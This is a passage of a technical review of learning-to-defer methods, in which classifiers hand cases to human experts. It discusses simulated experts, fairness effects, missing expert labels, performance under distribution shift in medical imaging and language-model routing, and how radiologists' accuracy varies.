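Later experiments followed the setup that Mozannar and Sontag used with CIFAR-10. Their expert labels images from the first k of the ten classes perfectly and picks one of the ten labels at random for the rest. With k = 5, the expert is right on every airplane, car, bird, cat and deer but on only about one in ten dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks, so its overall accuracy is 55%. For CIFAR-100, they lowered the expert's accuracy on the classes it knows to 94%, about the best that any model had reached at the time.

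In this design, predicting the expert's errors is the same problem as recognizing the image, so a good classifier already provides everything the deferral rule needs. If s is the total probability of the classes the expert knows, the expert's accuracy is s + (1 − s)/10. Suppose an image shows a cat with probability 0.6 and a dog with probability 0.4, and the expert knows cats but not dogs. The expert is right with probability 0.64 and the classifier with probability 0.6, so the system should defer. A good classifier would not be enough to predict the errors of a radiologist who misreads films for reasons that have little to do with the diagnosis.

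Other designs make the expert's skill harder to infer. In *Learning to Defer with Limited Expert Predictions* (Hemmer, Thede and colleagues, 2023), the classifier sorted CIFAR-100 images into 20 broad groups, while the expert knew 60 or 90 of the 100 specific classes. These were chosen so that the known classes tended to look alike. In Mozannar and Sontag's hate-speech experiment, the expert's accuracy depended on a tweet's dialect rather than its label.

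*Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models* (Pugnana, Massidda and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler design, with experts who are right on 100%, 80% or 60% of all inputs. Because each expert's accuracy is the same across inputs, this design shows how a system responds to a weaker human but not whether it can tell which cases the human gets wrong. When the expert was perfect and deferral carried almost no penalty, the system deferred every final decision.

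Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, object that in the usual simulations, an expert's accuracy depends on one feature of the case or on none. People's mistakes probably depend on how difficult a case is, and so on many of its features. Alves and colleagues simulated nine fraud analysts whose errors vary with the details of each financial alert.

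### Joint training against confidence comparison

In their CIFAR-10 experiment, Mozannar and Sontag deliberately weakened the classifier. The type of network they used can reach 96.2% accuracy with tuning and data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images), but they used a smaller one without augmentation, which reached 90.47% on its own. Averaged over the values of k, their softmax loss beat confidence comparison by 1.01 percentage points. Its advantage was 1.94 points over a system that learned to recognize the expert's classes and deferred on all of them. That system would be optimal if it recognized the classes perfectly, but when it mistakes an image for one of the expert's classes, it defers to an expert who can only guess. Systems trained with the mixture-of-experts loss never deferred.

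The softmax loss had its largest lead over confidence comparison when there was little training data, reaching 70.12% against 62.33% with k = 5 and 2,000 training images. Having to train two networks may not fully explain why confidence comparison did worse, because adding a second network to the softmax loss made no difference. On CIFAR-100, the softmax loss led by 1.60 points on average when the expert knew between 30 and 90 of the classes. Outside that range, the methods performed equally well.

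On text, the softmax loss's lead over confidence comparison almost disappeared. The task was to classify 24,783 tweets as hate speech, offensive language or neither. The simulated expert gave the right label with a probability that depended on whether a language model classified the tweet as African-American English, and otherwise guessed. When this probability was 0.75 for African-American English and 0.9 for other tweets, the softmax loss reached 92.91% accuracy and confidence comparison 92.42%. A system given the dialect and the expert's exact accuracy reached 93.22%, so a better loss could have added little.

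### An unfair system from a fair expert

Mozannar and Sontag also used the tweets to test whether deferral treats the two dialect groups equally. They measured the gap between the groups' false-positive rates, where a false positive is a harmless tweet flagged as hateful or offensive. The classifier alone had a gap of 0.226, and the expert, who was correct with probability 0.9 for both groups, had a gap of 0.03. Combining them by confidence comparison produced a gap of 0.449, about twice the classifier's and fifteen times the expert's.

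Here is one way this can happen, using invented numbers. Suppose the classifier wrongly flags 50 of every 100 harmless tweets in African-American English and 27 of every 100 other harmless tweets, a gap of 0.23. It is confident about 45 of the 50, so the system keeps those and the expert corrects the other 5. In the other group it is confident about only 2 of the 27, and the remaining 25 go to the expert, who clears 23. That leaves 45 false alarms in the first group and 4 in the second, a gap of 0.41. Neither group is worse off, but deferral has helped the second far more, because the expert never sees the false alarms that the classifier is confident about.

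A more biased expert can also produce a fairer system. When the expert made more mistakes on tweets outside African-American English and had a gap of 0.084, the system's gap fell to 0.151. Checking the classifier and the expert separately is therefore a poor way to judge the system's fairness. The softmax loss did not produce a significantly smaller gap than confidence comparison, and there was no reason to expect either method to control the gap, since neither includes it in its objective.

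### Learning from few expert answers

An expert who joins a hospital can't label 50,000 films to train the system. Mozannar and Sontag tested a procedure that needs fewer expert labels on CIFAR-10H, which records about fifty crowdworkers' labels for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. They simulated an "average annotator" by drawing one of those labels at random for each image, which was correct 95.22% of the time. They had the annotator's answers for 5,000 images but for none of the 50,000 in the main training set. They trained a network on the 5,000 to predict whether the annotator errs, used it to fill in the missing answers, and trained the system on both sets with the softmax loss.

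| Method | System accuracy | Coverage | Classifier accuracy on the images it kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax loss with filled-in answers | 96.29% | 51.67% | 99.20% |
| Softmax loss, then fine-tuning on the 5,000 recorded answers | 96.03% | 60.81% | 98.11% |
| Confidence comparison | 95.09% | 79.48% | 96.09% |

Confidence comparison did no better than asking the annotator about every image, though it needed the annotator for only a fifth of them. Most of the improvement came from the joint loss, since adding the filled-in answers to fine-tuning gained only 0.26 points. The averages also imply that the annotator was right on about 93% of the images the best system deferred and 97% of those it kept, so people and networks tended to find the same images hard.

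Hemmer and colleagues cut the number of expert answers needed much further. They train a network on the true labels, which are plentiful, so that it learns useful image features. A small predictor then uses those features to learn whether the expert is right. Its training is semi-supervised, combining a few images that the expert has answered with many that the expert has not. For instance, if the predictor is confident about an image, training pushes it to give the same verdict on a heavily distorted copy. The trained predictor then fills in the missing expert answers.

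With six expert answers per class, or 120 answers for 40,000 training images, the softmax loss achieved about 99% of the accuracy it had with expert answers for all the images. Hemmer and colleagues got similar figures with 12 answers from a real radiologist judging whether chest X-rays showed airspace opacity. These percentages are relative, so a system that was 90% accurate with complete answers would lose roughly one percentage point.

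Twelve films are too few to show much about where a radiologist goes wrong, since someone who misreads one film in ten would make about one mistake in twelve. The quality of the filled-in answers also did not improve with more data. Their F0.5 score, which combines precision and recall, was 92.6 with 12 answers and 92.0 with 500, whereas for the weaker simulated expert it rose from 79.7 with 40 answers to 87.0 with 5,000. The predictor may have learned little more than that this radiologist is usually right, which would be enough to set a sensible threshold on the classifier's confidence but not to identify where the radiologist tends to go wrong.

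Other studies changed which expert answers they collected. *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans* (Charusaie, Mozannar and colleagues, 2022) used active learning, in which the algorithm chooses which inputs the expert labels. Alves and colleagues trained one model of a whole team using only one analyst's answer to each alert, which is all that many workplaces record. In their simulations, this reduced the average cost of errors by 8.4%.

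### What errors in the filled-in answers do

Mozannar and Sontag, Hemmer and colleagues, and *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (Ramgolam, Carneiro and Chen, 2025) all fill in a missing answer with the more likely outcome, "right" or "wrong". This treats a probable outcome as certain. Suppose a radiologist is right on 60% of films of some type, and the data contain 100 recorded readings and 900 missing ones. Even a predictor that estimates the 60% exactly will mark all 900 as right, so the completed data will show the radiologist right on 960 of 1,000 films. If the classifier is right on 80% of these films, it should handle them itself, but the system will defer them to the radiologist and double its error rate from 20% to 40%. A radiologist who is right just under half the time would instead appear to be wrong on almost every film.

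A developer can avoid this by replacing 1{m=y} in the softmax loss with the predicted probability itself. The loss is linear in that term, so its average is unchanged when the probabilities are correct.

Hemmer and colleagues' simulated experts could hardly expose the problem, because they are always right on the classes they know and mostly wrong on the others. Ramgolam and colleagues programmed ten experts that are entirely consistent. With 100 answers from each, their method reached 88.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10, against 76.3% for the classifier and 82% for the experts. They acknowledge that the method needs experts who are consistently right or consistently wrong on each type of input, and that noise in the small starting set harms it disproportionately.

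Nguyen, Do and Carneiro (2025), in *Probabilistic Learning to Defer*, tested less consistent experts. Each of their two simulated experts was right on ten of CIFAR-100's 20 broad groups and wrong on half of the images in the other ten, with nothing in the image to show which half. They removed some of the recorded answers and compared three ways of handling the gaps. The first fills in the missing answers once, and the second ignores an expert on any image that the expert didn't label. The third, their own method, uses the expectation-maximization algorithm. It estimates a probability for each possible missing answer, retrains the models with those probabilities, and repeats. It can therefore correct early mistakes that the first method would pass on to the deferral rule.

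Each method's score is the area under its curve of system accuracy against coverage, multiplied by 100. The third column covers two ways of filling in the answers.

| Data set and experts | Answers missing | Filling in | Ignoring the gaps | Probabilistic method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, two simulated experts | 30% | 66.95, 67.39 | 72.80 | 73.33 |
| CIFAR-100, two simulated experts | 70% | 65.52, 66.52 | 67.68 | 71.19 |
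| Chaoyang (tissue images), two human experts | 50% | 88.12, 86.66 | 87.46 | 90.03 |
| MiceBone, eight human annotators | 70% | 80.60, 82.55 | 81.31 | 83.10 |

With complete answers, the CIFAR-100 score was 75.38. Filling in 30% of the answers lowered it by about eight points, and filling in 70% lowered it by only one or two more. The drop seems to depend more on what the method fills in than on how many answers are missing. With human annotators, filling in missing answers sometimes helped and sometimes hurt.

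Mistakes in the deferral rule do more harm when the expert is weak. When each expert in Ramgolam and colleagues' simulation knew only two of the ten classes, all four systems they tried did 0.9 to 12.3 points worse than using the classifier alone and never deferring. Poor estimates of the experts or a classifier weakened by joint training could explain the losses.

Filled-in answers can also affect groups differently. Hemmer and colleagues found no systematic increase in bias, but accuracy gaps between patients' age groups grew by 0.8 to 2.6 points on average with all three deferral methods they tested. Gaps between men and women shrank with two of the three.

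### What a programmed expert cannot show

The standard simulated expert's accuracy can vary far more between classes than real people's does. In CIFAR-10H, the average annotator was right on 91.0% of cats and 97.8% of horses, while Mozannar and Sontag's simulated expert with k = 5 is right on 100% of cats and 10% of horses. A method that detects a 90-point difference may miss a 7-point one, and a real expert's errors may not be predictable from the image.

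The size of the benefit also depends partly on the experimenter's choices. Ramgolam and colleagues gave their system a small network because a stronger one would nearly solve CIFAR-10 and leave little reason to defer. They also chose the experts' skill so that deferral would be worthwhile. With experts who knew eight classes, their systems gained 9.3 to 12.9 points over the classifier, but with experts who knew five, two of the four systems lost accuracy. Such a gain can't be carried over to a hospital, but a failure can be informative, because a method that never defers to an expert who is perfect on half the classes is unlikely to do better with one whose strengths are subtler.

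A simulated expert also performs the same in testing as in training, but the MiceBone annotators did not. When Nguyen and colleagues trained the simplest method on every answer, it favored the annotator with the best training record, who did less well on the test images. With 70% of the answers removed, a different annotator looked best, and the score rose from 79.58 to 81.31.

Finally, the program's accuracy doesn't depend on how many cases it receives. Nguyen and colleagues cite a radiologist who made a wrong diagnosis on a day with 162 cases, when the average was 50. Recorded human answers don't capture the effect of workload either.

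### Current rankings

Montreuil and colleagues, whose 2026 loss gives each expert a separate output, ran the widest recent comparison of losses. They trained on CIFAR-10 with 8, 16 or 32 simulated experts whose answers largely duplicated one another. Such extra experts add almost no information, so they should not affect a good method.

| Method | 8 experts | 16 experts | 32 experts |
|---|---|---|---|
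| Separate outputs (Montreuil and colleagues) | 91.8% | 91.9% | 91.9% |
| Classifier alone | 91.0% | 91.1% | 90.8% |
| Softmax loss that rewards one correct expert | 85.8% | 86.0% | 85.9% |
| Asymmetric softmax | 86.0% | 82.7% | 78.3% |
| Loss from *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* | 70.3% | 70.3% | 70.3% |

The original softmax loss and the one-vs-all loss also got worse as the number of experts grew. With several experts, most of these losses gave a system less accurate than a classifier trained without deferral, and the best improved on that classifier by about one percentage point.

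Methods tend to come first in their inventors' own tests, which is a reason to treat the ranking with caution. The loss from *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* did slightly better than the alternatives in its own paper, but in Montreuil and colleagues' test the classifier trained with it stayed at chance level and the system relied on the experts. That test used many near-copies of one expert, which suits a loss that treats each expert separately.

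The result with human answers is stronger evidence. On CIFAR-10H, Montreuil and colleagues drew 5, 10 or 20 real annotators and trained only the final outputs on top of a fixed network. Their loss gave the highest system accuracy each time. With the asymmetric softmax, classifier accuracy fell from 89.0% with five annotators to 47.0% with twenty. With the network fixed, the winning method was in effect confidence comparison, which had lost to the joint loss on the same photographs in 2020.

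These two findings are compatible, because the 2020 experiment had one expert and the 2026 experiment had at least five. Joint training's early lead has not carried over to settings with several experts, where a loss that makes the labels and experts compete can harm the classifier. With one expert, the lead was usually a point or two of accuracy, and in Mao and colleagues' 2024 comparison on human answers, the choice among six losses changed accuracy by less than a point. Joint training had its largest lead with a single expert and only 2,000 images, a case the newer benchmarks do not test.

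Separate training doesn't guarantee useful deferral either. Montreuil and colleagues tested their system on Covertype, a data set about forest types, with five pretrained models as the experts. The system was right on 93.4% of inputs, compared with 92.9% for a classifier trained alone. But the system's own classifier would have been right on 94.1% by answering every input itself, so deferring lowered the accuracy. Alves and colleagues still prefer separate training because analysts take days off, and a jointly trained classifier is weakest on the alerts that would have gone to them.

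## Experiments with shifted inputs

Most of the simulated experiments tested a system on the same kind of images it had trained on, but a hospital can't count on its images being similar. *External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU*, a systematic review of models that predict when intensive-care patients will deteriorate, found that researchers seldom test such models at new hospitals. Performance there tended to be lower than in the training data, often notably. A deferral system is more vulnerable to shifts than these models, because a shift can damage both the classifier and the deferral rule that should catch the classifier's mistakes.

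### Learned deferral against uncertainty thresholds

The simplest alternative to learned deferral is to defer based only on the classifier's uncertainty. Wundram and Baumgartner (2025), in *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?*, expected this to perform better when the inputs shift, because the developer never trains the system to recognize which cases to defer. They used 101,442 photographs of the back of the eye, about 3% of which showed glaucoma, a gradual loss of nerve fibres that can cause blindness. They set aside 20% of the photographs for validation and 10% for testing.

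They built seven systems around the same type of image network, and two of these learned to defer. The one-stage system used the logarithmic loss of Mao and colleagues (2024), which trains the classifier and the deferral option together. The two-stage system followed a design from Liu, Gallego and Barbieri's *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis* (2022). Its first stage is an ensemble of networks trained from different random starting points. A small second network takes the ensemble's outputs and either gives a diagnosis or defers.

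The other five systems put a threshold on uncertainty. The softmax method uses only the classifier's probability of glaucoma, p, and sets the uncertainty to 1 − 2|p − 0.5|, which is 1 when p is one half and 0 when p is 0 or 1. The other four produce ten slightly different probabilities for each photograph and use their variance:

- The ensemble method trains ten networks.
- SWAG trains one network, fits a normal distribution to the weights it passes through during training, and draws ten sets of weights from that distribution.
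- A Bayesian neural network learns a distribution over its weights directly, and the system draws from it ten times.
- Monte Carlo dropout runs one network ten times, each time switching off a random 20% of the features that feed the last layer.

Variance measures how much the ten results differ, not how uncertain the diagnosis is. If all ten probabilities are 0.5, the variance is zero, so the system keeps the photograph even though it can only guess at the diagnosis.

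Wundram and Baumgartner scored each system by its balanced accuracy on the photographs it did not defer. Balanced accuracy is the average of the classifier's accuracy on healthy eyes and its accuracy on glaucoma cases. A classifier that calls every eye healthy has an ordinary accuracy of 97% on these data but a balanced accuracy of 50%. Suppose a test set has 9,700 healthy eyes and 300 with glaucoma, and the classifier gets 97% of the healthy eyes and half of the glaucoma cases right, for a balanced accuracy of 73.5%. If the system defers 100 of the glaucoma cases the classifier would have missed, balanced accuracy on the rest rises to 86%. If it defers 100 that the classifier would have caught, balanced accuracy falls to 61%. Ordinary accuracy stays between 95% and 97% in all three cases.

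The experiment included no doctors' answers. Wundram and Baumgartner replaced the term in the original losses for whether the expert was right on each example with a constant. The losses therefore assume an expert who is equally accurate on every photograph, with the accuracy set by the constant. Chow's rule is optimal for such an expert, so all seven systems had roughly the same target rule, and the study tests how well each one detects the classifier's errors.

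### What happened to the deferral rules

Even on ordinary test images, both learned systems deferred well only at first. They began by deferring photographs they would have misread, but balanced accuracy on the remaining photographs started to fall at about 15% deferral for one system and about 40% for the other. The two-stage system had learned a shortcut of deferring mostly glaucoma cases, whether or not it would have diagnosed them correctly.

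The deferral rate was also hard to control. Each setting of the constant required training a new model, and small changes in the constant caused large jumps in the share of cases deferred. The ten models trained for each method therefore gave few data points at high deferral rates.

Balanced accuracy should rise as a system defers more cases. It did with the softmax method, SWAG and the Bayesian network, but it fell steadily with Monte Carlo dropout. The thresholds were hard to set because most uncertainty values were close to zero. A small change in the threshold sometimes made a system defer every case, and the Bayesian network's values differed only in the fourth or fifth decimal place.

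To simulate a shift, Wundram and Baumgartner corrupted the test photographs with five levels each of random noise and blur. Blur made little difference to most systems. Under noise, the two-stage learned system's balanced accuracy fell at every deferral rate, meaning that it consistently deferred cases it would have got right. Lowering the penalty for deferral sometimes made the one-stage system defer fewer cases. Only SWAG and the Bayesian network still worked as intended under noise. SWAG did best overall and Monte Carlo dropout worst.

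The researchers also tried a real shift, using photographs from a data set called Chákṣu, taken with a camera that was absent from the training data. Every classifier failed, as these figures for systems that defer nothing show:

| System | Balanced accuracy, original data | Glaucoma cases found, original data | Balanced accuracy, new camera | Glaucoma cases found, new camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
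| Ensemble | 73.5% | 49.4% | 50.8% | 4.2% |
| Softmax | 73.5% | 53.2% | 44.4% | 4.2% |
| SWAG | 76.6% | 70.5% | 46.1% | 70.8% |
| Bayesian network | 67.4% | 39.0% | 54.1% | 16.7% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 76.6% | 64.6% | 55.2% | 29.2% |
| One-stage learned deferral | 74.6% | 64.3% | 54.8% | 58.3% |
| Two-stage learned deferral | 71.1% | 44.2% | 49.6% | 0.0% |

A balanced accuracy of 50% is no better than guessing. SWAG still detected 70.8% of the glaucoma cases, but only because it also classified most healthy eyes as diseased.

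Wundram and Baumgartner judged that studying deferral with classifiers this poor would be meaningless, so they did not do it. But a hospital needs deferral most when its classifier has stopped working. It would have been useful to report the share of new photographs each system deferred with the settings chosen on the old ones, because a system that deferred nearly all of them would have handled the new camera well.

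The study is fair evidence that a learned deferral output can detect the classifier's errors less well than a simple uncertainty score, and that noise can make it worse still. It covers one data set and two learned methods, as Wundram and Baumgartner acknowledge. They also chose the final versions of the learned systems by validation loss and those of the other models by a ranking measure, which may explain part of the gap. Because the study has no human answers, it can't show whether a rule trained on doctors' real mistakes would have done better, or whether predictions of those mistakes would have stayed accurate under noise, which also makes photographs harder for ophthalmologists to read.

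### Confident mistakes

Uncertainty thresholds have failed on real shifts. In *Rescuing referral failures during automated diagnosis of domain-shifted medical images*, Srivastava, Patel and colleagues (2023) trained networks to detect diabetic eye disease on photographs from the United States and tested them on photographs from India, which differed in patients, cameras and image quality. The systems referred the most uncertain photographs to a clinician first.

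The researchers measured performance on the remaining photographs by accuracy and by AUROC, the probability that the model scores a random diseased eye above a random healthy one. The average in the table covers all referral rates. REMEDIS is a training method designed to make medical image models work on unfamiliar data.

| Model and test photographs | AUROC, no referral | AUROC, average | Accuracy, no referral | Accuracy, average |
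|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network, US | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Standard network, India | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Standard network with Monte Carlo dropout, India | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| REMEDIS, India | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.90 |

On American photographs, referring the uncertain cases improved both accuracy and AUROC. On Indian photographs, it lowered AUROC for every model. The standard network's AUROC, for example, was 0.91 on the half of the photographs it was most certain about but only 0.82 on the most certain 30%. Accuracy still rose on average, though by less than on American photographs, so the uncertainty scores were of some use.

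Srivastava and colleagues traced the problem to healthy Indian eyes that the models classified as diseased with high confidence, sometimes higher than for any eye they correctly classified as healthy. Suppose a classifier misreads 10 of 100 photographs and is almost certain about 4 of those 10. Referring the 70 least certain photographs leaves 30 with 4 errors, which raises the error rate from 10% to 13%. A confidence threshold can remove those 4 errors only by referring nearly every photograph.

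The way the networks learn image features seems to be part of the cause. REMEDIS includes a contrastive learning stage, which trains a network to recognize altered copies of the same image. The resulting features separated American from Indian photographs more sharply than they separated healthy from diseased eyes, perhaps because contrast and resolution differ between the countries. Srivastava and colleagues replaced this stage with one that reconstructs hidden patches of the image, combined it with other ways of choosing referrals, and report improvements over the baseline methods that are typically above 10%. They also found referral failures on chest X-rays.

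### What an uncertainty score leaves out

Wundram and Baumgartner argue for uncertainty scores because a system that isn't trained to defer can't learn a shortcut for deferring. A learned rule that has fitted the quirks of one hospital's data can also fail in ways a threshold can't. But an uncertainty score contains no information about the human. Suppose noise cuts accuracy on some photographs from 90% to 70% for the classifier and from 92% to 60% for the ophthalmologist. A perfect uncertainty score would rise on these photographs and the system would defer them, causing ten more errors per hundred than if the classifier had handled them.

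Information about the expert helped when Jitkrittum and colleagues changed the mix of classes between training and testing. They trained the classifier and the expert, a larger network, on versions of CIFAR-100 in which 25 or 50 of the 100 classes had 500 images each and the rest had 50 each, then tested both on equal numbers of images from every class. Their learned rule had little or no advantage over a confidence threshold when all classes were equally common in training, but its advantage grew as the training data became more skewed, because the expert was more accurate than the classifier on the rare classes.

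This shift was mild because only the mix of classes changed. Images of rare classes looked the same in testing as in training, and the expert was still better at them, so what the rule had learned about the expert still held. A new camera or a new country may change both how the images look and whether the expert is better at them.

### Uncertainty as an input to learned deferral

Liu, Gallego and Barbieri combine the two approaches. They train 50 networks to make the diagnosis. For each patient, another network takes the 50 probabilities and two measures of their uncertainty, and outputs either a diagnosis or "defer". One measure is the entropy of the votes, which is zero when all 50 networks favor the same diagnosis and highest when they split evenly.

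They compared this hybrid with ordinary learned deferral and with a threshold on the vote entropy. The tasks were diagnosing heart attacks from 13,805 hospital discharge summaries, predicting other illnesses from insurance records, and finding two lung conditions on chest X-rays. They measured each system's performance on the cases it kept using the F1 score, which combines the share of true cases found with the share of positive diagnoses that were correct. The table shows how many patients each system had to defer to reach a given score.

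| Task | F1 score reached | Learned deferral | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack | 0.88 | 55% | 38% |
| Other illnesses | 0.82 | 54% | 49% |
| Pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) | 0.96 | 69% | 36% |
| Pneumothorax (collapsed lung) | 0.84 | 75% | 51% |

The threshold did almost as well as the hybrid on heart attacks, reaching an F1 score of 0.90 with 51% of patients deferred, compared with 49% for the hybrid. On the insurance records it could defer at most 14% of patients, because the 50 networks agreed on all the others, including many they got wrong. That raised the F1 score only from 0.70 to 0.73. On both X-ray tasks the networks agreed on every patient, so the threshold could defer nobody. The hybrid could still distinguish between these patients, because 50 networks that all predict "effusion" may give it probabilities from 0.55 to 0.99.

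The networks were overconfident, so both right and wrong diagnoses had low entropy. Liu, Gallego and Barbieri also tried a threshold based on the probabilities themselves, but it didn't improve the F1 score.

The hybrid doesn't model the human either. Liu, Gallego and Barbieri assumed a constant cost for human evaluation, because few public data sets have several doctors' diagnoses for each patient. They suggest adding the doctors' uncertainty when such data exist. They also tested on patients from the same sources as the training data, so their results cover only deferral without a shift.

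Wundram and Baumgartner's two-stage system, a version of the same design, learned a shortcut and did poorly under noise. Liu, Gallego and Barbieri balanced their data by removing patients until the sick and healthy groups were about the same size, whereas only 3% of Wundram and Baumgartner's eye photographs showed glaucoma. A second network that works well on balanced data may learn something different when one diagnosis is rare, and data from real screening programmes look more like the glaucoma data.

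### Sending unfamiliar inputs to the human

Another approach is to check whether an input resembles the training data. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) gives the theoretical reason for doing so, which is that no guarantee can hold under an arbitrary shift without assumptions about the shift or the option to abstain on some inputs. In deferral, the system passes those inputs to a person, who can also make mistakes.

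Gao, Saar-Tsechansky and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Complementary Policies for Human-AI Teams*, put an out-of-distribution detector in front of a learned deferral system. The detector learns the boundary of the training data and sends any input outside it to the human. The deferral rule decides who handles the rest. Gao and colleagues argue that people adapt to unfamiliar cases better than algorithms do, and they cite a finding that four-year-old children outperform leading image-recognition systems on unusual pictures. A radiologist who has never seen films from a certain scanner may not have the same advantage.

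The experiments tested the system on simulated data, on images of digits from MNIST (handwritten) and SVHN (house numbers in street photographs), and on sentences from biomedical papers that crowdworkers had labelled. A simulated human read both kinds of digit equally well, with an accuracy drawn at random between 40% and 80% for each run. The scores below are total rewards, roughly the number of correct answers minus a penalty for each use of the human.

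| Test | Human alone | Algorithm alone | Learned deferral | Learned deferral with detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated data, small shift | 1,821 | 5,090 | 5,322 | 5,253 |
| Simulated data, large shift | 1,821 | 2,555 | 2,654 | 2,978 |
| Trained on house numbers, tested on handwriting | 34,835 | 30,098 | 35,109 | 35,120 |
| Trained on handwriting, tested on house numbers | 43,066 | 6,083 | 19,912 | 43,066 |
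| Biomedical sentences, 30% used for training | 425 | 347 | 327 | 425 |

The fourth row shows most clearly how a learned deferral rule can fail after a shift. The algorithm had become almost useless on house numbers, yet the rule still sent it so many of them that the system scored less than half of what the human would have scored alone. When the shift was from house numbers to handwriting, which is easier, the system slightly outperformed both the human and the algorithm.

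The detector fixed the fourth case by sending every image to the human, and it sent every biomedical sentence to the human too. Gao and colleagues tuned its sensitivity on a small sample of labelled examples from after the shift (150 for the sentences). A hospital with such a sample could compare the radiologist's accuracy on it with the classifier's and switch the classifier off, so these two results don't show that a detector can pick out individual cases. The large simulated shift is better evidence, because there the system with the detector beat both the human and the algorithm. But its lead over plain learned deferral was about 320 points, and plain learned deferral's score had a standard error of about 240.

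A detector that overrides the deferral rule ignores what the system has learned about the expert. Charusaie and Samadi show how to include both in one rule. They start from a limit on how often the classifier may answer inputs from outside the training distribution. Let f_in(x) and f_out(x) be how common an input like x is in the training distribution and in the unfamiliar one. The optimal rule is then to defer when

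P(m=y|x) + k · f_out(x)/f_in(x) ≥ max over j of P(y=j|x)

where k is just large enough to meet the limit. Suppose k is 0.05, the classifier's probability of being right is 0.95 and the expert's is 0.85. On a familiar film with a ratio of 0.2, the left side is 0.86 and the classifier answers. On a film with a ratio of 4, it is 1.05 and the film goes to the expert. If the expert were right on only 60% of such films, the left side would be 0.80 and the classifier would keep the film.

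Using this rule requires estimating the ratio, which takes either examples of unfamiliar inputs or assumptions about them. A hospital could get examples from a scanner it has just installed, but it would have to guess about one it hasn't bought yet. The estimates of the classifier's and the expert's accuracy also come from familiar data, so they are least reliable where the ratio is high. Charusaie and Samadi's experiments concern fairness limits, so this version of the rule remains untested. An attacker can also alter inputs to change who answers, and Montreuil and colleagues cite work on defending both one-stage and two-stage systems against this.

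### Language models

Language model routers provide further tests of shifted inputs. A router chooses which of several models should answer a query, so it works like a deferral rule whose experts are all programs. Its developers can run every model on every query, so they have far more expert answers than a hospital does.

How much accuracy a router loses depends on how far the new queries are from its training data. *LLM Router* (2026) trains routers on the internal activity of a language model as it processes the query. When trained on science and technology questions and tested on the humanities and social sciences, its router lost only 0.74 percentage points of accuracy. It lost 11.43 points when all the questions from one benchmark, HLE, were left out of the training data. In that test, the router scored 0.64 at ranking queries by whether a model would answer them correctly, where guessing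 scores 0.5, and rival routers that used only the meaning of the query scored at most 0.55. *SeLMRoute* (2026) also reports that every router lost accuracy on a data set missing from its training data, and that leaving out a whole type of task made routing harder still.

A router can lose accuracy and still be worth using if it beats sending every query to the best model. *Embedding Geometry Shapes LLM Routing* (2026) found that none of its routers did so on unfamiliar data when accuracy was the only goal. To beat that policy, a router has to find the queries that the best model gets wrong and a weaker model gets right. Some of these cases may be due to chance, since a model can answer the same question differently each time and the researchers collected only one answer from each model. In a hospital, the equivalent policy is to send every film to the best reader. A deferral rule that can't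 beat this policy after a shift only saves that reader time.

### Refitting at a new hospital

A developer can also refit the rule on local cases. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (Dvijotham, Winkens et al., 2022) describes a deferral system called CoDoC as robust to various forms of distribution shift, after tests on mammograms from the UK and the US and on chest X-rays from a tuberculosis screening programme in Bangladesh. Unlike the glaucoma systems, CoDoC learns from clinicians' recorded verdicts as well as from true diagnoses. Its deferral rule takes only the confidence score of an existing diagnostic model as input, so it needs relatively few cases to fit.

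For one of the two American mammogram collections, however, the researchers fitted the rule on 7,074 of the collection's examinations and tested it on another 7,074. This shows that the method works in a new place after refitting, but not that a rule fitted in one country works in another. Refitting also requires enough cases of disease. Only 61 of the 14,148 examinations showed a cancer, and the researchers split them evenly, which left about 30 cancers for fitting the rule. To avoid overfitting such small samples, Dvijotham and colleagues smooth the distributions of scores before comparing the model with the clinician.

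A refitted deferral rule reflects only its last batch of local cases unless it is updated continually, which researchers have tried on corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs. The batch has to include clinicians' answers as well as true diagnoses, because a new hospital also has different clinicians.

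## Experiments with experts who change or were never seen in training

Refitting a deferral rule to a new hospital's clinicians is not enough, because clinicians tire, recover, take holidays and change jobs. The rule then relies on estimates of human error that describe a different person, or the same person when they were performing better.

### How much human accuracy moves

Mammogram readers' specificity fell from 82.74% in the early morning to 71.70% in the late morning. In *Effect of time of day on radiology image interpretations*, Alshabibi, Suleiman and colleagues (2020) found that it was back up to 81.39% between 2 and 4 in the afternoon but fell again to 73.95% between 4 and 6. The time of day had no significant effect on how many lesions the readers found.

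These figures are weaker evidence of fatigue than they look. The study collected 197 assessments from 197 radiologists, so it seems to have compared different people at different hours rather than the same people over the morning. The researchers adjusted for experience and fellowship training, but the late-morning readers may have differed in other ways. The radiologists were also reading test sets in a workshop, where a third of the cases were malignant.

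Evidence from daily practice is mixed on whether error rates in reading scans change with the time of day. *Radiologists Make More Errors Interpreting Off-Hours Body CT Studies during Overnight Assignments* (2020) examined 10,090 scans that 32 radiology fellows read by day and by night, according to AuntMinnie's *CT interpretation errors more common after hours*. The rate of errors that affected patients' care rose from 1.1% in the first half of the day shift to 2.6% in the second, and from 2.5% to 3.7% during the night shift. By contrast, *Discrepancies between Radiology Specialists and Residents in Fracture Detection from Musculoskeletal Radiographs* found no significant effect of the day or the time of day.

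Backmann, Larsen and colleagues (2021), in *Does it matter for the radiologists’ performance*, analysed 2,937,312 readings from Norway's breast screening programme by their position in the batch. True and false positives both became less common later in a batch, which suggests that readers grew more reluctant to flag films. Such a shift can lower the 0-1 loss. For example, if 60 of 10,000 women have cancer and a reader goes from catching 48 cancers with 400 false alarms to catching 45 with 300, her errors fall from 412 to 315. A system that maximizes accuracy would then defer more films to her, even though she misses more cancers.

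Large drift also seems to be rare on easy tasks. Mou and colleagues looked for it in CIFAR-10H, where 2,571 crowdworkers each labelled 200 photographs. Only 18 of them were more than 10 percentage points less accurate in the second half of the session than in the first, and nine of those 18 had passed the data set's attention checks.

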